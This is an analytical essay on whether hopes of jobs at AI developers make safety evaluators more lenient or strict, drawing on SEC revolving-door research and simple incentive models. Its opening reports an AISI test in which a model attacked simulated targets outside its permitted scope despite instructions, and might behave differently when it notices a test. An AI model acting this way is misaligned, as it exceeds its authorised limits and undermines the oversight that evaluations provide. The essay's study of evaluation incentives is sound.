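METR published its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report in the same month as this disclosure. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. Its main evidence was a survey that asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest probability an employee could choose was "<50%", so someone who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was zero.

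METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field. It judged the report's evidence inadequate and pointed out that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. It could instead have endorsed Anthropic's conclusion and treated the survey as a minor weakness. When Anthropic planned corrections, METR published a second version of its review that took them into account, but recommended that readers use the original.

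METR had to use discretion even in this review. It graded several problems as "significant" but none as "critical", a label it reserved for problems likely to affect the key conclusion. Without the outside evidence, METR would probably have asked for much more information and might have called some problems critical. In November it reviewed the same section of Anthropic's next risk report, so readers can check whether it applied the same standard both times.

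AISI's September 2026 test of GPT-6 Astra was strict in a different way. It checked whether the model would attack targets outside the limits of a security test, as AI systems had already done in real incidents. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that AISI switched off the filters that normally block such activity, to see what the model would attempt. GPT-6 Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of its runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 never did.

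A more lenient evaluator could have found excuses for the model. The model often asked for permission before an attack, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. The original instructions might also have left room for doubt about which targets were allowed. AISI rewrote them to state that only the listed, local systems were in scope, and the model still occasionally carried out complete attacks on simulated internet targets. AISI also said the main weakness of its test was that the model might have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation.

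### Why these examples don't reveal the effect of job prospects

METR depends on companies to give it access voluntarily, which is enough to explain its concessions. Some employees may also have wanted jobs at the companies they assessed, but the disclosure offers no evidence either way.

The strict findings are just as hard to interpret. Under the human-capital hypothesis, an ambitious evaluator might scrutinise Anthropic's survey closely to display a skill that employers value. But an evaluator with no interest in a job could report the same flaws because they were there. Someone who hoped to join OpenAI would risk little by criticising Anthropic. An evaluator who wanted to please a future employer could still report faults that were too obvious to hide, but put less effort into elicitation, where few people would notice.

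A published report gives the view of a whole organisation, so outsiders don't know who argued for harsher wording or a longer test, or where those people hoped to work next. To isolate the effect of job prospects, researchers would have to compare many judgements by evaluators whose prospects differed but who saw similar evidence and depended equally on the developer for access.

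## How the prospect of a job can change an evaluator's judgement

An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer has reason to be lenient or strict, depending on what developers look for when they hire. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) centres on the same issue for trial lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. These lawyers have reason to enforce the rules energetically if law firms want technical expertise, but to spend more time networking and less on their cases if firms want influence over people who still work at the SEC.

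### What employers must observe and value

The most familiar worry is that an evaluator will be lenient to win a company's goodwill, and that the company will later repay her with a job. Brezis and Weiss (1997) describe a regulator's later job as an implicit bribe if it pays more than the regulator could otherwise earn, and one that a company can offer where open bribes are too risky. To reward the right person, a developer would need to know that the evaluator had grounds for a harsher finding and held back. A clean report doesn't establish this, because the model may have been safe. A developer that has tested its own model may recognise weak elicitation without knowing whether it was a favour or incompetence, and a company has little use for an incompetent researcher.

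When a developer decides whether to hire an evaluator, it already has her report. Rewarding her with a job therefore makes sense only if the developer gains something more, such as leniency from the next evaluator or influence over the colleagues she leaves behind.

Under the skill mechanism, the employer pays for what a person can do now, which it can judge from an interview or her code. It need not know how she treated anyone in the past. Che (1995) argued in *Revolving Doors and the Optimal Tolerance for Agency Collusion* that a regulator's efforts to improve her qualifications for industry may also make her better at regulating. For example, an evaluator who learns to build better scaffolds becomes more useful to developers and also elicits more capability from the models she tests.

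The prospect of a job at a developer can improve an evaluator's work only if the two jobs need the same skills. If developers mostly want people who can train larger models, an ambitious evaluator might spend working hours learning to do that and neglect her tests. Skilled evaluators are also more thorough, but not always harsher, because they are more likely to find a dangerous ability that exists and have better grounds for clearing a model that lacks it.

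Signalling matters when employers can't observe ability directly and have to infer it from results. In one version of Che's argument, as deHaan and colleagues describe it, officials learn nothing on the job that employers want. Some are more able than others, and outsiders recognise them by their tough enforcement, so officials work harder at it. The signal works only if the employer sees the result, knows whose work it was and believes that a weaker candidate could not have achieved it.

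Prosecutors meet these conditions unusually well, because trials are public and the lawyers appear under their own names. Miller and Curry (2026) quote Judge Rakoff's view that the revolving door may slightly discourage prosecutions for white-collar crime. He thinks the "career-making benefits" to the successful prosecutor more than make up for this, at least when the defendant is a senior figure.

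AI evaluators get less individual credit because outsiders usually can't tell who spotted a flaw. The developer that dealt with the evaluators may have a better idea, so the company that can best see an evaluator's skill may also have the most reason to resent it. Trying to impress employers can also lead evaluators to exaggerate if employers notice only dramatic findings. Evaluators have more reason to be accurate if employers can check later whether a warning was right.

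Wentong Zheng (2015), in *The revolving door*, argued that officials can also create demand for the services they will sell after they leave, whereas explanations based on favour, skill and signalling take the industry's needs as given. Enforcers might bring more cases, claim jurisdiction over more conduct and seek higher penalties. Rule-makers might prefer flexible standards to bright-line rules, and complex rules to simple ones. Chicago Booth's *How "Revolving Doors" between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight* describes a related idea, "regulatory schooling", in which insider knowledge of complex rules makes a regulator more attractive to a bank.

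Demand creation works as long as an employer faces requirements that it can't easily meet and values people who understand them. The employer doesn't need to know how a particular official behaved. AI evaluators have less scope for this than the SEC, because most of them can't write binding rules or impose penalties. But they advise governments and help to develop standards. They could appear strict by recommending that every developer submit a long safety case in a format that few people outside the testing bodies know how to write, even if this made no model safer.

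An individual junior tester has little reason to push for such a requirement, since everyone with the same expertise would benefit whether or not they had pushed for it. The head of an institute has more influence over the result. Zheng presented the theory as a neglected possibility and left testing it to later research.

### A model with one judged developer and several rivals

A simple mathematical model shows how these pressures combine. Suppose k developers might hire an evaluator, and she finds a real fault in an AI system built by one of them. She can be strict and report it plainly, or be lenient and play it down.

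Strictness lowers her chance of a job at the developer she is judging by a percentage points. It raises her chance at each of the other k − 1 developers by b points, because they see that she is good at finding faults. If every job pays the same and her chances are small, strictness changes her overall chance of a job by about (k − 1)b − a points. It therefore pays when:

(k − 1)b > a

In an example with four developers, being strict loses her 6 points at the one she judges and gains her b points at each of the three rivals. If b is 1, she gains 3 points in total, so she does better by being lenient. If b is 3, she gains 9, so she does better by being strict. The table adds two cases with a different number of developers. All the numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured a or b for AI evaluators.

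| Developers (k) | Loss at the judged developer (a) | Gain at each rival (b) | Total gain at rivals | What helps her job prospects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 1 | 3 | Leniency, by 3 points |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 9 | Strictness, by 3 points |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | Leniency, by 3 points |
| 8 | 6 | 1 | 7 | Strictness, by 1 point |

An industry with few employers is therefore more likely to reward leniency, even if each employer admires strict work. If two of the four developers merged, the evaluator would have one fewer rival developer to impress.

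Adding the points is only an approximation, because a second offer is worth less to someone who already has one. Suppose each of four developers would otherwise have a 10% chance of hiring her, independently of the others. With b at 3, strictness raises her chance of at least one offer from 34.4% to 36.8%, a gain of 2.4 points instead of 3.

Either a or b could be negative. A developer might want to hire the person who found its worst fault, as the construction firm might hire the inspector who found the crack. In that case a is negative, and strictness can improve the evaluator's job prospects at every developer. If the developers all regard a harsh evaluator as a troublemaker, b is negative, and strictness hurts her prospects more when there are more rival developers.

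Pay also affects the result, because the evaluator has to weigh each chance of a job by how much better that job would be than staying where she is. With four developers and b at 3, strictness lowers her chance at the judged developer by 6 points and raises her chances at the other three by a total of 9. If the judged developer's job is worth twice as much to her as a rival's, losing those 6 points is as bad as losing 12 at a rival, and leniency is again the better choice for her. The two options are equal when its job is worth one and a half times as much. A developer whose shares people expect to rise sharply could therefore attract more leniency than its competitors.

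A lenient evaluator also risks being found out. In the case where b is 1, leniency is ahead by 3 points before this risk is counted. If there is a 2% chance that someone discovers what she did, and discovery would hurt her twice as much as a job would help her, the expected harm is 4 points, which puts strictness 1 point ahead. If the chance of discovery is only 1%, the expected harm is 2 points, and leniency stays 1 point ahead.

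Concern for the public can lead an evaluator to report a fault even when her career incentives favour hiding it. At a 1% risk of discovery, she will report it if informing the public is worth more to her than one percentage point in her chance of being hired. Being strict is the better choice for her when its benefits at rival developers, the risk of discovery it avoids and the value she places on an honest report together outweigh the loss at the developer she is judging.

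An evaluator who exaggerates a model's faults is more likely to be exposed than one who understates them, because the developer has more reason to challenge a false accusation than a false reassurance. Concern for the public also discourages exaggeration. An evaluator who cares about accuracy will resist inventing a fault to impress a rival developer for the same reason she will resist hiding one.

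### Employers that were not judged

Strictness is much more attractive when the likely employer is not the company being evaluated, because a is then near zero. If a is zero, any positive b makes strictness advantageous, so one interested employer is enough, rather than four.

SEC lawyers who go into private practice are often in roughly this position. They join law firms, which defend accused companies but don't pay the penalties. A severe SEC may even bring such firms more business. A lawyer can still lose something by being severe, since a firm may remember one who was hard on its client. deHaan and colleagues also point out that charging a chief executive personally can antagonise influential people who might hinder the lawyer's career.

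Evaluators judge frontier developers, which are also the employers that can most easily offer them higher pay than the testing bodies do. AISI and METR deal with several developers, so a researcher at either may well have tested models from any developer that offers her a job. She can judge models more freely if she hopes to move to a university or another evaluator.

In *The Job Rating Game*, Kempf (2017) found that optimistic ratings significantly improved credit analysts' chances of joining an investment bank only when the analysts had recently rated that bank's issues.

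### When job prospects can improve oversight

Che's article is the main theoretical source for the idea that a revolving door can serve the government's interests. Besides his arguments about skill and signalling, Che argues, more surprisingly, that tolerating some collusion can help. A regulator who might profit from a secret deal with a company has more reason to look for faults, because she has nothing to trade until she finds one. Some of these deals fail, and the public then benefits from her extra work.

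Suppose an honest but unmotivated inspector finds 20 faults a year and reports them all. Another, hoping for deals, finds 50. If 40% of her deals succeed, she hides 20 faults and reports 30, so the public learns of more faults than it would from the first inspector. If 70% succeed, she hides 35 and reports only 15. These figures are invented to illustrate that the argument holds only if the prospect of a deal leads an inspector to find more additional faults than her successful deals hide.

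The extra effort that favours might encourage from inspectors would be a poor defence of them in AI evaluation. If an inspector hid a fault as a favour to a developer, the developer could use it to improve its model, but the officials deciding whether to allow a release would not know about it. Her extra effort is also less useful to those officials if the faults she hides are the most dangerous ones.

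In *Behind the Revolving Door*, Salant (1995) models the regulation of public utilities. A utility may have to spend heavily on equipment before it knows how future regulators will treat the investment. In the model, incentives to invest are minimal if managers and regulators serve fixed terms that end together. Staggered terms and a revolving door can improve the utility's performance, because each side can respond to what the other did earlier.

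deHaan and colleagues cite Salant for the idea that SEC staff might enforce aggressively to signal their competence. Salant's own summary concerns cooperation and investment, so it gives little support to the claim that job prospects make overseers strict. AI evaluators don't set the prices a developer may charge, and the nearest parallel may be access. A developer might open more of its records if it expected future evaluators to treat it fairly. This could make tests more informative, though the same trust could make evaluators reluctant to publish a damaging result.

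Analysts at credit rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, resemble AI evaluators more closely than utility regulators do. *Credit Ratings Accuracy and Analyst Incentives* (Bar-Isaac and Shapiro, 2011) models analysts who start at an agency and either stay or move to a bank. The agency can pay them for accurate work, but it doesn't benefit from their abilities once they leave.

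Ratings in this model become more accurate when the agency monitors its analysts more closely. Higher bank profits also make ratings more accurate, which Bar-Isaac and Shapiro describe as a positive revolving-door effect. But a higher chance that analysts will leave doesn't always improve accuracy. One plausible reason is that it gives analysts more reason to develop abilities that banks want, but gives the agency less reason to invest in analysts it expects to lose. METR or AISI might therefore benefit if some of their staff hoped to leave, but suffer if nearly all of them did.

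### How hiring can create a norm of leniency

An evaluator who does a company a one-off favour may get nothing in return, because the company has no reason to reward the evaluator for a report it already has. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, show how repeated dealings can overcome this problem.

In one model, a policymaker repeatedly decides whether a company may sell a new product, and a different expert investigates each time. If the product is unsafe, the expert finds evidence of the danger. He can't invent evidence, but he can sometimes hide it, at some loss to himself. The policymaker allows the sale unless the expert reports a danger. Afterwards, the company may offer the expert a job.

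If the company needed approval only once, it would pay the evaluator no more than other employers would. Knowing this in advance, the evaluator would have no reason to hide anything. If the company will need many more approvals, a generous job offer also shows future evaluators that a clean report pays. If it stops making such offers, they will stop helping it. That threat makes the company's unspoken promise of a well-paid job believable, if the company cares enough about future profits.

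De Chiara and Schwarz derive the largest premium over the normal wage that experts could believe in:

δq(1 − η)G / (1 − δqη)

Here G is what an approval is worth to the company, q is the chance that the product is unsafe, and η is the chance that the expert can't hide the evidence. δ is the company's patience, which is close to 1 if the company values future profits almost as much as present ones.

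For one of their graphs, De Chiara and Schwarz set G at 20, q at 0.5 and η at 0.8, with a cost of 0.5 to an expert who hides evidence. One product in ten is then unsafe with evidence that the expert can hide, so a norm of leniency is worth 2 to the company per decision, before it pays for the jobs. If δ is 0.9, the company can credibly offer a premium of up to about 2.8, more than five times the expert's cost. With these numbers, capture becomes possible once δ exceeds about 0.23, so the company need not be very patient.

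The company in the basic model can't see what the expert found, so it has to pay the premium after every clean report, including the honest ones. A developer that had already tested its own AI model could be more selective about which clean reports it rewards.

A job can influence future experts in a way that a secret bribe can't, because they can see it. When a company pays a bribe in secret, they can't tell whether it kept its word, so it gains no reputation for doing so. A job also has an innocent explanation, since the company can say that it wanted the person's skills. Nobody needs to make an explicit offer, because experts can learn what companies reward by watching where their predecessors went to work. An investigator who searched for an agreement might therefore find nothing even if the effect was strong.

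Frontier AI meets some of these conditions. A few developers deal repeatedly with a few evaluators, and one favourable report could be worth a great deal to a company that wants to release a model. But future evaluators would have to know that an earlier evaluator had written favourable reports and then got a job with the developer. METR's confidentiality rules can hide who tested a model. Elizabeth Kelly's move to Anthropic is a weak basis for a norm on its own, especially without evidence that she was lenient, though staff at the evaluators may know of other such moves.

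The model also leaves out one reason an expert might be strict. In the model, he can earn the same normal wage at other organisations whatever he reports, so b is zero. If rival developers paid more for people who had found serious faults, the company would need to pay a larger premium to keep its experts lenient. The policymaker could create a similar incentive by paying a bonus for reporting danger, or by letting experts join the company only if they had reported danger.

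### Incentive and selection

Even if evaluators who leave for developers turn out to be stricter than their colleagues, the hope of a job may not be the reason. Strict evaluators may be more likely to leave, and this selection effect can produce the same figures as an incentive.

In a hypothetical case, evaluators who later join developers find eight serious faults a year each, and those who stay find five. A ban on moving would reduce the first group's figure to five if job prospects caused the difference. If that group were always better at the work, its members would still find eight for as long as they stayed, although some might never have become evaluators under a ban.

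deHaan and colleagues say that this distinction is not necessarily relevant to policy, because the SEC obtains the tougher outcomes in either case. That is true of what it has already gained. It doesn't settle what would happen if the rules changed, and for that the cause matters a great deal. They did try to separate the two. They took account of whether a lawyer had attended an Ivy League law school and how long she had worked at the SEC, and they estimated each lawyer's likelihood of leaving.

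Selection also affects who becomes an overseer. Bond and Glode (2014), in *The Labor Market for Bankers and Regulators*, noted that the models of Che and of Bar-Isaac and Shapiro take a person's chance of moving as given. They instead asked which people start in regulation and which leave. They assumed that everyone would get the same benefit beyond pay from working as a regulator, such as the satisfaction of public service.

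They find that the less able workers go into regulation. A simplified example shows why. Suppose a bank pays $300,000 when a task succeeds and nothing when it fails. A less able worker succeeds half the time and expects $150,000. A more able worker succeeds 80% of the time and expects $240,000. Both value public service at $30,000 a year.

A regulator can attract the less able worker by paying $240,000 for each success, because her expected pay of $120,000 plus the $30,000 that public service is worth to her matches the bank's offer. The same terms are worth $222,000 to the more able worker ($192,000 in expected pay plus the $30,000), which is $18,000 less than she could expect at the bank. For the more able worker, the satisfaction of public service makes up for a smaller share of the pay she gives up.

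In Bond and Glode's model, regulators lose their best workers when banks boom, and misconduct increases. In a later version, people become regulators to learn rather than for the satisfaction of service. Less skilled people start out as regulators, and those who succeed in building their abilities move to banks in mid-career. The people who leave would then be more skilled than those who stay, even if nobody had changed a judgement to please a prospective employer.

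The model's assumption that everyone values independent testing equally may not hold at METR and AISI. If the most skilled safety researchers also care most about this work, some will accept a large pay cut to do it. The model still suggests that a sharp rise in developers' pay could weaken evaluation by drawing skilled people away, without making any evaluator more lenient.

Selection can also make evaluators who join developers look lenient. A researcher who sincerely believes the risks are small may write milder reports and feel more comfortable joining a developer. Her belief explains both, so the job prospect need not have influenced her.

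Comparing evaluators who left for developers with those who stayed can also miss the effect of job prospects. An evaluator who softened a report in the hope of an offer that never came would count as someone who stayed. If many people did this, both groups would be lenient, and researchers would find little difference between them. A better test would follow the same people as their prospects changed, for example when a developer froze hiring. If evaluators then became stricter towards that developer but not others, selection would be a poor explanation because the people being compared would be the same.

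### Sympathy and conscious favour

deHaan and colleagues distinguish currying favour with a future employer from undue sympathy with an industry where someone used to work. Sympathy requires no plan. A former developer employee might accept a weak safety argument because she has heard it many times from people she respects. Irving's "AI lab blinders" were a problem of this kind.

Leniency that an evaluator consciously trades for a job should respond to circumstances differently from leniency that comes from sympathy. An evaluator who is trading leniency for a job will be most lenient towards companies that might hire her, and more careful when she thinks others could catch her. She loses her reason to be lenient if the job becomes unavailable. A sympathetic evaluator may stay lenient even when she could be caught or has no prospect of a job, and may be lenient towards companies where she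 would never want to work.

The prospect of a job probably often influences evaluators without their noticing. An evaluator who imagines herself on a developer's safety team may start to find its explanations more convincing. Threatening to punish deliberate favours would do little to prevent this, because she would not think she was doing the developer a favour. A second reviewer who did not want to work there would be more likely to notice the change, unless they both had the same outlook.

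### Evaluators who care more about the mission

One objection to all these models is that people who care most about money would not work for AISI or METR. Many evaluators could already earn more at a developer, and some left one to do independent work. If they have turned down higher pay once, the prospect of earning it later may not affect their reports.

There is good reason to doubt that pay alone makes evaluators lenient. In the small model, an evaluator who values an honest report enough will be strict whatever the jobs are worth. But a job at a developer offers more than pay. A researcher who wants AI to be safe may think, as Irving once did, that most of the important research belongs inside the companies that train the models and decide when to release them.

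The wish for influence can draw a person into government and later out of it. Bond and Glode quote a former SEC lawyer who described working there as "an opportunity to make policy", and note that the benefit of being a regulator could come from a desire for power as easily as from altruism. If an AI evaluator came to believe that developers influenced how the technology turned out more than governments did, she could want to join a developer even if she didn't care about the salary.

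An evaluator who wants influence may even set her hopes on a single company. Several developers can offer a large salary, but perhaps only one is about to build the model that worries her most. She could also tell herself that years of improving safety from within would outweigh the harm of softening one report. She would find it harder to recognise this reasoning as self-interest than a wish for shares.

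Evaluators who care about the public can still be lenient for reasons other than the prospect of a job. In *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, Leaver (2007) modelled public-spirited officials who make inefficient decisions to avoid criticism, keeping interest groups quiet and their own mistakes out of public view. An evaluator might likewise drop a finding that a developer would dispute loudly, even if she never wanted to work for that developer.

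A sense of mission can also make the prospect of a job harmless, or even useful. Some evaluators would join a developer only if it took criticism seriously. They could treat a harsh report as a test of the company, because they would not want to work for one that rejected them over it.

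## Evidence from financial regulators: SEC lawyers and bank supervisors

Researchers can compare SEC lawyers who later left with colleagues who stayed, because court records list the lawyers on each civil case and legal directories show where they went next. deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015) did this in *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes* for 336 lawyers and 284 civil cases about misleading company accounts, covering 1990 to 2007. Overall, lawyers who later joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC had obtained tougher results while at the agency, which supports the human-capital hypothesis. The effect sizes come from the paper's September 2014 draft.

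### How deHaan and colleagues measured strictness

deHaan and colleagues began with a list of 865 enforcement actions over accounting. They kept only cases that the SEC took to a civil court, because the records of its administrative proceedings did not name its lawyers. They then traced the lawyers through legal directories, networking sites and disclosure letters obtained from the SEC. When they finished collecting data in 2011, 196 of the lawyers (58%) still worked at the SEC, 103 (31%) had joined private law firms and 37 (11%) had gone elsewhere.

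They used three measures of strictness:

- How much money the SEC collected.
- Whether criminal proceedings accompanied the civil case, since the SEC can refer a case to the Justice Department.
- Whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive personally.

The study did not count victories, because 93% of the cases settled. A settlement can mean that the SEC almost dropped its charges or that the defendant accepted every penalty the SEC wanted.

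These measures can mislead in individual cases. In 1998 the SEC charged eight people with faking customer orders at Oliver Transportation, a defunct trucking company. It agreed not to seek civil penalties from the five who settled at once, because they could not pay. A low total in such a case does not mean the SEC's lawyers were lenient.

Four SEC lawyers appear on the Oliver docket, and the study assigns all four the same result. The court record would not show whether one of them had pushed for heavier charges and another had resisted. The sample has 666 pairings of a lawyer with a case but only 284 cases, so it contains far fewer separate outcomes than pairings. deHaan and colleagues adjusted their statistical tests for this overlap.

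One of the four, William Baker, later joined the law firm Latham & Watkins, which defended clients in six of the sampled cases, so he received a score of six. Lawyers who stayed at the SEC, or who joined an employer that never appeared for the defence, scored zero. The score is a rough guide to how much the new employer would value SEC experience.

### Leavers compared with stayers

Before adjustment for differences between cases, lawyers who left for law firms had the tougher record on two of the three measures. The gap was widest for those who joined the most specialised firms.

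| Lawyer's later career | Lawyer-case pairings | Criminal proceedings | Chief executive charged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed at the SEC, or left for an employer other than a law firm | 478 | 42% | 52% |
| Joined any law firm | 188 | 51% | 60% |
| Joined a firm that defended at least two sampled cases | 59 | 56% | 73% |
| Joined a firm that defended at least four sampled cases | 33 | 63% | 82% |

The 188 pairings include the 59, which in turn include the 33. The amount of money collected did not differ significantly between the groups.

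deHaan and colleagues then took account of the company's size and finances, the seriousness of the violation, press coverage, the number of SEC lawyers on the case and each lawyer's education and experience. After these adjustments, lawyers who left for law firms in general looked much like everyone else. The one significant difference was that they had collected more in cases where the SEC collected anything at all.

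The pattern was more consistent for lawyers who joined specialist firms. According to the 2014 draft, a one-unit rise in the score, roughly the step from a typical leaver's new firm to one at the 75th percentile, went with:

- 28% more money collected, among cases where the SEC collected any
- a 6.8% higher likelihood of criminal proceedings
- a 7.4% higher likelihood of a charge against the chief executive.

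The result for chief executives was significant only at the 10% level, looser than the usual 5%. The 28% may also be too high. It seems to come directly from a coefficient on the logarithm of the score, and going from one defended case to two adds less than one unit on that scale. If the researchers added one to each score before taking logarithms, a common way to deal with zeros, the same coefficient implies an increase of about 12%.

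They also looked at people who had moved in the other direction. They could identify the lawyer's job before the SEC for 195 of the pairings, and 141 of these involved someone from a law firm. Those lawyers got much the same results as their colleagues. This is some evidence against the fear that people from industry go easy on their old side, although a sample this size could miss a modest difference.

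### Washington, and friends left behind at the SEC

The published paper reports some evidence of rent-seeking among SEC lawyers in Washington, where the agency has its headquarters. Lawyers there can more easily get to know senior officials, and a law firm may pay for those connections. About 35% of the lawyers in the sample worked in the city, and they were more likely than the others to leave the agency.

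The Washington exception is narrow. Outside Washington, lawyers who later left for specialist firms had more criminal proceedings in their cases than their colleagues did. In Washington there was almost no difference (the two relevant coefficients in the 2014 draft, 0.888 and −0.929, nearly cancel out), so the lawyers who left for these firms were about as strict as their colleagues, not more lenient. On damages and charges against chief executives, the link with specialist firms was no weaker in Washington than elsewhere.

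deHaan and colleagues ran five comparisons of this kind, each with three outcomes. With 15 tests at the 10% level, one or two significant results could easily arise by chance. That is a reason for caution about Washington, and equally about any isolated result in the other direction.

The study also found that the SEC collected less money when the defence firms employed more former SEC lawyers, which is another sign of rent-seeking. The SEC was no less likely to pursue criminal proceedings or charge the chief executive in those cases. Here the influence comes from former staff who still have friends at the agency.

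*The SEC Revolving Door and Comment Letters* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a similar pattern outside the courts. The SEC sends companies comment letters about their public filings. Companies that used former SEC lawyers had about 32% lower odds of amending their filings after a comment letter, and their shares then performed 3.9 percentage points better. Lawyers who had recently left the SEC accounted for these results. The researchers attribute this to familiarity with former colleagues, though recent leavers would also have more current knowledge of what the SEC's reviewers will accept.

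The court results for specialist firms, even if they are right, address only the worry that officials go easy on companies while they still work at the agency. An official who was strict in office could still use her connections to lobby the agency after she leaves.

### Does the result support signalling?

deHaan and colleagues' main finding fits the signalling model, since specialist firms see SEC lawyers' public record at close range. But a lawyer who learns a great deal about SEC enforcement becomes both a tougher prosecutor and a more useful defender, whether or not anyone watches her cases. That explanation also predicts stricter work from lawyers who go to specialist firms.

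Younger lawyers should gain more from a strong signal because they have longer careers ahead of them. In one of their smaller tests, deHaan and colleagues compared leavers on either side of 17 years after the bar exam and found no difference in strictness. In another, lawyers bound for specialist firms were more likely to have criminal proceedings in cases against local companies. This fits signalling, because local law firms would have noticed those cases more easily, but the result was significant only at the 10% level and did not extend to the other two measures.

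A signal should also lose its value once a lawyer has a new job. In cases that ended within a year of a lawyer's departure, the SEC was less likely to charge the chief executive. This could mean that the lawyer no longer needed to impress anyone, or was doing favours for her next employer's clients. DeHaan and colleagues found no significant difference when they compared late and early cases by the same lawyers, but they had only 15 lawyers and 54 pairings.

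#### Who hired the lawyers

The lawyers in the study went to work for defence firms, not for the companies they had sued. None joined a law firm they had faced in the sampled cases. Four joined a firm that at some point defended a case alongside a firm they had faced, and in three of those instances the two firms first worked together after the lawyer had left the SEC.

Defence firms don't pay their clients' penalties, so these lawyers had little to gain from leniency. Some credit analysts appear to have favoured companies that might later hire them directly, and the study's result doesn't rule out that officials do the same.

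The firms do, however, share an interest in the defence side. ProMarket describes research that found none of the identified SEC enforcement lawyers of 2015 had left for traditional plaintiffs' work, which means suing companies on behalf of their shareholders. None of the division's upper or middle managers in January 2020 had done such work before. The article suggests that this may be "cultural capture", a shared outlook that requires no bargain with any employer. If the whole division thought like defence lawyers, leavers and stayers would be similarly lenient, and comparing them would not reveal the leniency.

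#### Whether abler lawyers leave

Selection is a serious rival explanation for the tougher results of lawyers who joined law firms. Graduates of Ivy League or similar law schools account for 36% of these lawyers' pairings, but only 17% of the others. If those graduates are better at their work, selection alone could explain the difference in results.

The main pattern held after accounting for each lawyer's estimated likelihood of leaving. deHaan and colleagues also argued that if ability alone explained the pattern, all the best lawyers who left should have had tough records, not just those who joined specialist firms.

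That argument would be convincing only if specialist firms hired lawyers of the same ability as other firms do. Specialist firms may be better at recognising good enforcement lawyers, or able to pay more for them. When deHaan and colleagues replaced their score with a ranking of law firms by prestige, the cases handled by lawyers who joined more prestigious firms also involved more criminal proceedings and more charges against chief executives. They took this as further support for the human-capital hypothesis, but we would expect the same result if the best lawyers got the best jobs.

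Superior ability could conceal leniency. Suppose a lawyer could persuade the SEC to charge the chief executive in 80% of her cases, but holds back and does so in 70%. If her colleagues try their hardest and manage 60%, she still looks stricter than they do. The results for SEC lawyers show that any leniency among those who left was too small to make their records worse than average, but they don't rule out leniency.

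### Investigations that never reached a court

Favours could be easiest to hide before litigation begins, since the two sides may be in contact long before then. The SEC does not publish the investigations it drops, and the study excludes actions that ended without civil litigation. If a lawyer persuaded her superiors to close an investigation, it would not appear in the sample.

deHaan and colleagues tried to test the possibility indirectly. When a scandal fills the newspapers, the SEC can hardly decline to act, so a lawyer who wanted to help the company would have to do so later, by bringing milder charges. They found no sign of milder results in the most heavily reported cases. But publicity also makes mild charges riskier, since journalists and politicians are watching. A lawyer might do favours only in obscure cases, and this test would not detect them.

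A better defence of the study is that most of the lawyers it covers probably had little say over which cases to bring. Investigators gather the evidence, and a separate trial unit normally takes over once the SEC has decided to pursue charges. The missing investigations may therefore do little to distort a comparison of trial lawyers with one another. But that comparison leaves out the investigators and managers who were best placed to drop a case.

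#### Disclosure forms from former staff

Former SEC employees must file a form if they intend to represent someone before the agency within two years of leaving. *Dangerous Liaisons* (2013), a report by the American watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), found that more than 400 former employees filed almost 2,000 of these forms between 2001 and 2010. POGO called this "the tip of the iceberg", because the duty to file ends after two years. An earlier POGO report, *Revolving Regulators*, also identified people who may have failed to file required forms.

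The forms show that former SEC staff were routinely in contact with the agency. They do not record whether the SEC then made concessions, or how the former staff had behaved while they worked there. There could be just as many forms even if former staff had obtained nothing from the SEC.

POGO has more direct evidence from the SEC's own inspector general, who identified cases in which the revolving door appeared to help fend off enforcement, including cases involving the investment bank Bear Stearns and Allen Stanford's Ponzi scheme. deHaan and colleagues accept that such cases may exist, since their results describe only the average. A few favours to the right companies could do great harm without changing an average across 284 cases, but a few scandals aren't enough to conclude that favours are common.

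#### Senior officials

Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, judged the research on ordinary enforcement staff inconclusive and turned to the SEC's elite, where they considered the risk of capture unexplored. Peter Bresnan made the kind of move they had in mind. He was a deputy director of the enforcement division until December 2007, when he joined the law firm Simpson Thacher & Bartlett. Two years later he notified the SEC that a client had retained him in connection with the agency's case against Bank of America.

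A senior official can influence which industries the SEC investigates and what penalties it normally seeks. Her decisions affect both the lawyers who will leave and those who will stay, so comparing the two groups can't show whether she was lenient. deHaan and colleagues had no detailed data on seniority and said their study did not cover the SEC's leadership.

The sample does include at least one senior official, William Baker, who was an associate director of enforcement. Top officials are too few for a reliable statistical comparison, and their public profile may restrain them. An ambitious director could also build a reputation on famous prosecutions. The trial lawyers' records are not enough to determine which of these incentives is stronger at the top.

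#### Hayes's verdict

The harshest published assessment appeared in the same issue of the journal. Hayes (2015), in *Discussion of “The revolving door and the SEC’s enforcement outcomes”*, called the study interesting and creative but considered its limitations "too great to allow for meaningful conclusions". Among other things, she questioned how it measured revolving-door incentives and regulatory oversight, which were both central to the study.

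A lawyer's incentives and the quality of oversight are both hard to measure. The study uses the job a lawyer eventually took as a proxy for her incentives, so it misses lawyers who hoped for an offer that never came. It uses penalties as a proxy for the quality of oversight, although a small penalty may be right in a weak case.

The best reply is that the three measures have different weaknesses but still point in the same direction for lawyers who joined specialist firms. Random measurement error would usually make a real relationship harder to find. But a systematic difference, such as greater ability among those lawyers, could affect all three measures at once, so Hayes is right that the study can't establish the effect of job prospects. The study still has some descriptive value because it shows that, on average, lawyers bound for defence firms didn't have visibly softer court records.

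### Bank regulators and the timing of their moves

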